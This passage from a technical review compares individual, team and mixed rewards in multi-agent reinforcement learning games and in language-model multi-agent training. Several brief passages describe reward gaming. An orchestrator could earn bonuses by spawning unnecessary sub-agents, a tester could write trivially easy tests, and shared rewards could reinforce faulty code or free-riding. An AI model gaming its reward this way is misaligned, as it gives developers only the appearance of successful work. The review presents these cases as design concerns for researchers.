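Gift Refinement also needs full sharing. A token is worth 1 to the agent that uses it, but if the agent gives it away, the recipient gets three tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute the need for full sharing to a particularly strong incentive to free-ride. But if the recipient uses the tokens, the giver loses 1 and gains three times the ratio, so giving benefits the giver at any ratio above one third. Giving is therefore already the better choice at 0.5, where the return is only 299. At that ratio, each agent keeps a third of its reward, and a gift is worth a net 0.17 to the giver, compared with 0.4 under full sharing. A learner may need the stronger incentive to discover giving.

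### Social value orientation

Guo and colleagues also varied social value orientation, or SVO, a setting for how an agent wants reward to be divided between itself and others. It takes the form of an angle. At each step, the actual division also has an angle:

actual angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0 degrees if only the agent earns reward, 45 if it earns as much as the others on average, and 90 if only the others earn reward. The agent trains on its own reward minus a penalty of w times the difference between the actual and target angles, where w is a weight.

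| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1,060.25 | 1,410.53 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 |
| Coins | 11.81 | 60.38 | 160.43 | 162.25 | 162.46 |
| Gift Refinement | 104.29 | 105.09 | 105.22 | 107.38 | 227.95 |

The returns mostly rise in jumps, at target angles that depend on the game. In Coins, a target of 45 degrees is enough for nearly the full return. Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open have their largest jump between 45 and 67.5 degrees, and in Gift Refinement the return barely changes before 90 degrees. Similarly, behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma with mixed rewards did not change until the weight on the partner's reward passed a threshold.

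Targets of 0 and 90 degrees, the ends of the scale, differ from individual and team reward. If the others earn 1 each and the agent earns nothing, it receives 0 under individual reward. With a target of 0 degrees and the weight of 0.5 listed for Clean Up, it receives −0.79 if the code measures angles in radians. This penalises the agent for the others' success, which is closer to envy than to indifference. Agents with this target earned far less than agents trained on individual reward in four games, including Coins (12 against 39). Agents with a target of 90 degrees earned more than agents trained on team reward in Clean Up (1,411 against 970) and less in Gift Refinement (228 against 505).

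Guo and colleagues picked the weight w that worked best at 90 degrees and used it for every angle, so other weights might improve the results at smaller angles. The agents in these runs are the most altruistic in the study, but their settings list `shared_rewards=False` and the reward type as "individual", so a reader who checked only those two entries would think the agents were selfish.

### The reward behind the MAPPO results

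MAPPO agents cleaned 133.99 river tiles in Clean Up, more than IPPO agents did under either reward. Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's strong performance there to its value network, which receives information from all agents and, they say, encourages prosocial behaviour. But they list shared rewards as True for MAPPO in Clean Up and as False by default for IPPO. Running both with the listed settings therefore compares agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own rewards, and most of the difference in cleaning would probably come from the reward.

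The fair comparison for MAPPO is IPPO trained on team reward, which cleaned 109.54 tiles, but MAPPO also had twice the learning rate and collected data from 4 copies of the game instead of 256. The paper lists MAPPO's settings only for Clean Up, so MAPPO could have been trained on either reward in the other eight games.

VDN, which learns a single team value, cleaned only 13.71 tiles, little more than selfish IPPO. A team objective makes cleaning worthwhile, but the algorithm still has to learn to clean. Guo and colleagues think VDN failed in the harder games because it represents the team's value as a sum of per-agent values, which can't capture how the agents' actions depend on each other.

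### Foraging, where interests mostly agree

The agents' interests conflict much less in level-based foraging than in Clean Up. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, Atrazhev (2023) trained seven algorithms on level-based foraging with individual reward and with the sum of all agents' rewards. He tuned the hyperparameters separately for each reward and ran every combination ten times.

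In the smaller task, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid must work together to collect each item. In the larger one, three agents on a 10 × 10 grid can collect some items alone. Both tasks also have a version in which agents see only two squares in each direction. The scores below are returns averaged over all of training, so they reflect how fast agents learn as well as how good their final policy is. Each cell gives the score for individual reward first, then for team reward.

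| Algorithm | Small grid | Small grid, short sight | Large grid | Large grid, short sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.56 |
| QMIX | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.56 |
| VDN | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| IPPO | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.39 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| MAPPO | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.46 |
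| IA2C | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.67 |
| MAA2C | 0.78 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.69 |

Individual reward scored higher in 14 of the 28 comparisons and team reward in the other 14. The split depends mostly on the algorithm. Independent Q-learning and QMIX did better with individual reward in every task, while IA2C, MAA2C and VDN did better with team reward in every task. The two PPO methods did better with individual reward in every task except the small grid with full sight.

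The scores for QMIX and VDN are weaker evidence about selfish training, because both methods fit a single team value. If the code fits that value to each agent's reward in turn, the best fit is the average of those rewards, which is still a team objective.

The small grid is a strict test of the explanation based on conflict and noise. Because cooperation is forced, each agent's reward is a fixed share of the total, so changing from individual to team reward cannot alter the best policy or add noise from events in which an agent had no part. The results with full sight partly agree with this. Every algorithm reached a best return of 1.0 under both rewards, but IA2C and the PPO methods learned much faster on team reward. With short sight, IPPO's best return was 0.95 on individual reward and 0.63 on team reward.

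Something other than conflict or noise from teammates must have caused these differences. The size of the reward may be one cause, and the separately tuned hyperparameters may be another. If the agents have levels 1 and 2, the weaker agent's own reward is a third of the total, so summing the rewards triples what it receives. As for tuning, Atrazhev's earlier comparison used hyperparameters that Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned for team reward, and took the team-reward curves from their published results. QMIX seemed to learn the small grid about twice as fast on individual reward in that comparison, but after separate tuning, individual reward led there by only 0.75 to 0.69.

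Atrazhev's explanation is that individual rewards vary more, which helps PPO escape a poor policy it would otherwise settle on early but makes IA2C and MAA2C unstable. He calls this a possible trade-off between bias and variance and recommends testing it in games simple enough to solve by hand.

On the large grid, agents can compete for items, but the return measures only how much food the team collects, so team reward could have changed how the agents divided the food without affecting these scores.

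### Batteries in five houses

Atrazhev ran a similar comparison in CityLearn, a simulation of home energy use. Each agent decides every hour whether to charge or discharge the battery of one house in Fontana, California. The data cover five houses over a year.

In CityLearn, the reward that the thesis calls individual adds what the agent's own house saves in electricity and emissions costs to what all five houses save together, and replaces any negative result with 0. Because the agent's own house is one of the five, its savings count twice, while those of each other house count once. Ignoring the replacement of negative values, the agent's own house has a weight of one third, compared with one fifth under a plain team average. The two training conditions therefore differ much less than they do in foraging.

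Each result is divided by the result for the same houses without batteries, so lower is better and a value above 1 means the batteries made things worse. Ramping measures how sharply the district's demand changes from hour to hour. Each cell again lists the mixed reward first.

| Algorithm | Electricity price | Carbon emissions | Peak demand | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 1.371 / 1.363 | 1.485 / 1.464 | 1.485 / 1.694 | 2.865 / 2.966 |
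| IA2C | 1.384 / 1.329 | 1.503 / 1.502 | 1.589 / 2.356 | 3.166 / 3.567 |
| MAPPO | 1.378 / 1.351 | 1.522 / 1.417 | 1.801 / 1.612 | 3.359 / 3.033 |
| IPPO | 1.234 / 1.196 | 1.460 / 1.417 | 1.820 / 2.549 | 3.225 / 3.634 |

Team reward gave lower prices and emissions, the two quantities in the reward, for all four algorithms, though often by very little. For every algorithm except MAPPO, the mixed reward gave lower peaks and smoother demand, which no agent was rewarded for. Atrazhev gives most weight to these two measures because houses have to coordinate to improve them, so he prefers MAA2C with what he calls individual reward, but someone who cared about the training objective would choose team reward.

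With either reward, every trained agent did worse than having no battery at all. A simple rule that charges in the morning and discharges in the evening beat them on every measure. Part of the problem may be that the reward never goes below 0, so an agent that wastes electricity can receive the same reward as one that leaves its battery alone. In foraging, MAPPO mostly did better with individual reward and MAA2C with team reward, but the battery study found the reverse, so the foraging results don't show which reward suits an algorithm in general.

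### Individual rewards in StarCraft

SMACv2 gives all units the same reward, but researchers on a 2026 workshop project also used it to train agents on individual rewards. Their page of saved policies, *rl-workshop-2026*, lists three MAPPO runs with individual rewards and three with the team's average reward, all with six Terran units and two million training steps. Agents trained on individual rewards won 1.7 per cent of their battles, and agents trained on the team's average won 25 per cent.

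An individual reward in StarCraft depends on how the programmer credits each unit, so it could favour different behaviour from a team reward even though all the units are on the same side. A reward for damage, for example, would undervalue units that draw fire away from teammates. This could offset any benefit from the cleaner signal that individual reward might provide. The individually rewarded agents may also have been undertrained, as two million steps is a short run.

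The project mainly tested whether the reward changes what a network represents internally. An early abstract, *Feedback Attribution Determines Representation Geometry*, reported that team reward had a measurable effect on the representations of agents in Tribal Village, a 12-agent game. A probe (a small classifier that tries to identify an agent's role from the network's internal activity) scored 0.92 for individually rewarded agents. According to *rl-workshop-2026*, however, the Tribal Village agents failed a check against agents that do nothing or act at random. Their networks hadn't learned to play, so differences between them are weak evidence of how reward affects competent agents.

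The later version, *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026), uses competent agents in SMACv2 battles between two teams of five Protoss units and reaches a different conclusion. The probe scored 0.75 for agents trained on team reward, about the same as for agents trained on individual reward. Hiding each unit's own type from its observation lowered the score to 0.49. In these battles, what the agents could see determined how the network separated their roles, and the choice of reward mainly affected their behaviour.

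### Rewards that change from episode to episode

All of these experiments keep the same sharing rule throughout a training run or change it in a few stages. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) draws a new rule for every episode. Some agents are on their own, and others are in groups that share rewards to random degrees. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of who shares with whom and is told how unreliable that reading is. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, with no sharing and no uncertainty.

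One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an average of ten rounds in training. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. Whatever the partner does, cooperating in a round costs a player 2 and gives the partner 4. If w is the weight on the partner's reward and 1 − w the weight on the player's own, the effect of cooperating on the player's mixed reward in that round is

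4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2

which is positive if w is above one third. In some training episodes a player therefore gains by cooperating immediately, and in others it does not. A player that is unsure of its partner's weight can learn about it by watching what the partner does.

Agents trained on their own rewards alone always defected. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with each other in the original game, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This is an advantage over fixed team reward, which in Melting Pot often produced agents that strangers could exploit. In a three-player version, the agents usually treated a player they had never faced according to how they had seen it behave towards others.

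Agents never learned to reciprocate when Baker kept random sharing but removed the uncertainty, using teams that shared rewards almost equally. Each agent then knew whether its weight on its partner's reward was about one half or zero, so it could always cooperate with a teammate and always defect against anyone else without paying attention to what the other player did. In the test game nobody has a teammate, so an agent that had learned this rule would always defect.

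## Reward assignment when one language model plays several agents

A large language model can also play several agents. One copy might receive a prompt to plan a program and another to write it. The prompts let a single set of weights behave differently in each role, much as an agent index does in a game. Training treats each text the model generates as an action. Usually no game supplies the rewards, so developers write their own scoring code, which determines whose reward each role learns from.

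Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no value network. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a program scores them, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation.

### A planner and a coder

Suppose a planner and a coder share one model. The planner writes a plan in a required format, and the coder turns it into a program. In one attempt, the program passes its tests and the coder's output has the right format, but the plan fails its format check. The team's outcome is 1 if the tests pass, and each role's own score is 1 if its output has the right format.

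The planner's advantage also depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose there are three more, all with well-formatted plans, and the tests pass in only one of them. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the first attempt gives:

| Rule | Planner's reward | Coder's reward | Planner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copied to both roles | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Own score only | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
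| Outcome plus own score | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

Copying the outcome makes the badly formatted plan more likely, because the plan led to a working program. The other two rules make the plan less likely, and since the advantage applies to the whole plan, they also discourage the ideas that made the program work. With equal weights, the mixture gives the planner the same reward for a badly formatted plan that works as for a well-formatted plan that fails. Doubling the weight on the outcome would change the advantage to +0.25.

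If each role's own score covers only format, neither role is rewarded for producing working code under the second rule. A developer could use the test results as the coder's own score, but the planner would still receive no reward for a plan that works.

### The outcome copied to every role

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent its own weights but the same joint reward. They make the shared reward explicit by modelling the problem as a Dec-POMDP. Their method, MAGRPO, takes the team's return in each attempt, subtracts the average return across the group of attempts, and uses the result as every agent's advantage.

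In the coding experiments, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The joint reward covers the code's structure, syntax and unit tests, with a bonus if the main function calls the helper. One example task is to return the larger of two values, which may be numbers or text. The helper can crash if the second value is text, but the main function catches the error and computes the answer itself. If the code passes the tests, both agents receive the same reward, including the bonus for calling the helper. Training can therefore reinforce the faulty helper, just as a team reward in SMAC can reinforce a marine that stands still.

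The accompanying library, CoMLRL, also uses the joint return in every agent's update. By default, it trains two agents with four responses each. The user supplies one reward function, and none of the listed MAGRPO settings gives agents separate rewards. The documentation describes the baseline in one variant, MARLOO, as the mean return of "other agents", but the formula averages the returns of the other attempts at the task. Subtracting the teammates' average would give every agent an advantage of 0, because they all have the same return.

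CoMLRL normally pairs the four helper responses with the four main responses in order, which gives four joint attempts. The `cross` setting instead runs each helper with all four main functions, which gives 16 attempts and makes a helper's average result depend less on any one main function. In both settings, the objective is the team's return.

Other systems give the same outcome reward to roles that share weights. In *DecArena* (2026), one policy makes all the decisions for a decentralised team. Each complete run earns one reward, and comparing it with the rewards from other runs of the same task determines the update for every decision in the run. The search system in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a rewriter that produces search queries, a reranker that selects results and an answerer.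 According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), the system's training method passes the final answer's reward back to all three roles and combines their losses to update one shared model. This training is cooperative because the roles share a reward, not because their losses are combined.

A final reward copied to every decision becomes less informative as runs get longer, because every decision receives the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a form of GRPO that works this way, using one final reward per run to determine the advantage of every agent's outputs. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, warns that sharing a reward this way can make credit harder to assign and let agents free-ride. Most academic methods in that survey train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, whereas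 Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) turns the joint reward into a separate signal for each role, based on the role's marginal influence on the result. As with credit assignment in SMAC, the aim is still to improve the team's performance.

### The argument for a joint reward

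Liu and colleagues argue that individual rewards need careful design and can lead a team to a poor result. In their example game, two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. The pair's total reward is 10 if both choose action 1, 7 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose action 2.

Suppose each agent receives 5 when both choose action 1. When their actions differ, the agent that chose action 2 receives 6 and the other receives 1. An agent whose partner chooses action 1 gains by choosing action 2, so separate agents can settle on different actions and receive 7 in total instead of 10.

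One model that cannot tell the roles apart does even worse when trained on individual reward. If it chooses action 1 with probability p, that action earns 1 + 4p on average and action 2 earns 6p. Action 1's advantage is therefore 1 − 2p, so training settles at p = 0.5, where the pair earns 6 on average. With the joint reward, action 1's advantage is 7 − 4p, which is always positive, so the model learns to choose action 1 every time and the pair earns 10.

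Splitting the reward differently removes the problem. If the agent that chose action 2 receives 4 when the actions differ, and its partner receives 3, both agents prefer action 1 even when each is trained on its own reward. Liu and colleagues think such splits become harder to find with more agents and longer tasks.

In cooperative coding tasks, a pair of agents trained on a joint reward scored 71.2 per cent on the unit tests, compared with 40.1 per cent for an untrained pair of the same size that also worked in parallel. The experiments did not include language models trained on individual rewards, so they are evidence that training on a joint reward helps, but not that it works better than training on individual ones.

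### The outcome plus each role's own score

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use a mixture in their method, AT-GRPO. Each agent's reward is

α × team reward + own score

They set α to 1 "without further tuning". The formula is the same whether the roles share a model or have separate ones. With the smaller of their two models, separate weights scored higher than shared weights on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (24.0 against 20.9 per cent) but lower on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench (35.2 against 39.6).

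One team consists of a coder and a tester. The team reward is the share of a fixed set of tests that the coder's program passes. The tester's own score depends largely on whether a correct reference program passes the tests it writes. A tester trained only on that criterion could write very easy tests that a correct program would pass but that would reveal few mistakes. The team reward encourages tests that help the coder improve.

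In the code for this team, the mixture affects only the tester. PettingLLMs' *Agent Functions*, part of the documentation for AT-GRPO's library, shows that the tester receives its own score plus the coder's pass rate. The coder receives its own pass rate twice, so its reward is twice the team's outcome. Neither function contains α.

The weight also differs between the paper and PettingLLMs' example configuration, which sets `alpha` to 0.7 and the policy mapping to `shared`. The library's documentation gives the same formula as the paper, so an agent's own score always has a weight of 1. At an `alpha` of 0.7, the outcome therefore makes up only 41 per cent of the total weight, but a reader used to settings like `local_ratio` could easily take 0.7 to mean 70 per cent.

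In AT-GRPO, the reward also affects which actions the team takes during training. At each turn, the model generates four candidate responses for a role, and the system carries out the one with the highest reward. Changing α can therefore affect what the other roles see next as well as the weight updates.

In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 system, an orchestrator assigns work to parallel sub-agents. According to Zhang, the orchestrator's reward also combines the task outcome with bonuses, which it earns for speeding up the work and for getting the sub-agents to finish. Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero during training so that the orchestrator can't keep earning them by starting unnecessary sub-agents. OpenAI Five's individual reward was also a temporary aid.

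### Rewarding an answer for what follows

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, train language models to solve problems by discussion. In each turn, every agent writes an answer after reading the previous ones, and a separate model, the verifier, scores each answer for how likely it is to be correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the average score of all agents in each later turn. With three turns and no discounting, the reward in the first turn is

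(own score now + group average in turn 2 + group average in turn 3) / 3

An answer that scores 0.2 but helps raise the group's average to 0.8 and then 0.9 earns a reward of 0.63. The agent's current score makes up half of the reward in the second turn and all of it in the last.

This rule leaves out teammates' scores from the current turn. The agents answer at the same time, so one agent's answer cannot affect those scores, and including them would only add noise. The reward is still a mixture, because the agent's current score counts in full while each score from a later turn is divided by the number of agents. Each agent also has separate weights for every turn.

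Park and colleagues describe the rewards in MAPoRL as aligned but not identical across agents, but Zhang's survey lists it among the methods with a shared team reward. The survey's 84 entries include 10 with shared rewards, 4 with individual rewards and 15 with hybrid rewards. Zhang chose the entries by hand and warns that the counts do not show how common each type is. "Hybrid" covers any combination of reward types, such as an outcome reward plus a bonus for using tools, so it need not mix own and team reward. In all the hybrid entries, the developers set the weights by hand.

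### When the group is the team

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, lets the programmer choose how to assign rewards. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.EnvGroupBuilder*, a reward function can use every run in a group, although many score each run independently. A group can also represent the players in one multi-agent game.

The same documentation explains that algorithms like GRPO compute each advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, which causes a problem if the group consists of two partners in a cooperative game. If both receive the same team reward, their advantages are 0 whether they succeed or fail, so they learn nothing from it. If they receive individual rewards of 1 and 0, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Each partner's advantage is then higher when the other does badly, so training makes them compete even though the game is cooperative.

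Subtracting the players' average reward has no effect in a zero-sum game, because that average is already 0. Thinking Machines' *Multiturn Training* includes a zero-sum example in which a policy plays tic-tac-toe against itself. For a cooperative game, the programmer should compare each team's reward with those of other teams attempting the same task.

In a second example, Twenty Questions, one language model asks questions to guess a hidden word and another answers them. Thinking Machines' *RL Environments* explains that both start from the same Llama model, but only the one asking questions is trained. There is therefore no need to choose between own and team reward.

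The main systems differ as follows:

| System | Reward each role learns from | Weights | Default or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO and CoMLRL | joint return | separate for each agent | joint return, stated in the paper |
| DecArena | one reward for the whole run | shared | outcome copied to every decision |
| AT-GRPO | α × team reward + own score | shared or separate | α = 1 in the paper, 0.7 in the example configuration |
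| MAPoRL | own current score and later group averages | separate for each agent and turn | formula stated in the paper |
| Tinker | whatever the reward function returns | shared in tic-tac-toe | the programmer chooses |

### No reliable ablation yet

There appears to be no reliable experiment with language models that changes only whose reward each role receives, as SocialJax did for games. The closest is a table in PettingLLMs' *Ablation Studies*, which gives these scores in per cent:

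| Reward | Plan-Path (navigation) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME24 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 89.0 | 22.1 | 14.5 |
| Mixed | 96.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Own only | 68.0 | 19.8 | 11.2 |

The mixture has the highest score in every column, but there are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The table labels α = 1 "global only" and describes α = 0.7 as 70 per cent global and 30 per cent local. Under the library's formula, however, α = 1 weights the two parts equally, and no value of α removes the agent's own score. Zhao and colleagues also report using α = 1 for their results, while the table lists α = 0.7 for its best row.

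The scores in the mixed row also don't match any single configuration in the paper, because they combine results from shared and separate weights. With the smaller model, Zhao and colleagues report 96.0, 20.9 and 16.7 for shared weights, and 97.0, 24.0 and 13.3 for separate weights.

The paper includes an experiment that changes what the agents are rewarded for. Zhao and colleagues replaced their detailed scores with the simple ones from the planner example, a team reward for success and an individual score for correct format. The success rate fell from 93 to 89 per cent on Plan-Path and from 96 to 93 per cent on the puzzle game Sokoban, and stayed at 99.5 per cent on Sudoku. Each role received the team reward plus its own score in both versions, so the experiment does not show what either part contributes.

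The methods in a comparison can also differ in both algorithm and reward. *MAS-OPD* (2026) removes the role-specific rewards from its MAGRPO baseline to preserve that method's original shared reward. This is faithful to MAGRPO, but the comparison then has the same flaw as comparing MAPPO trained on individual rewards with QMIX trained on merged ones.
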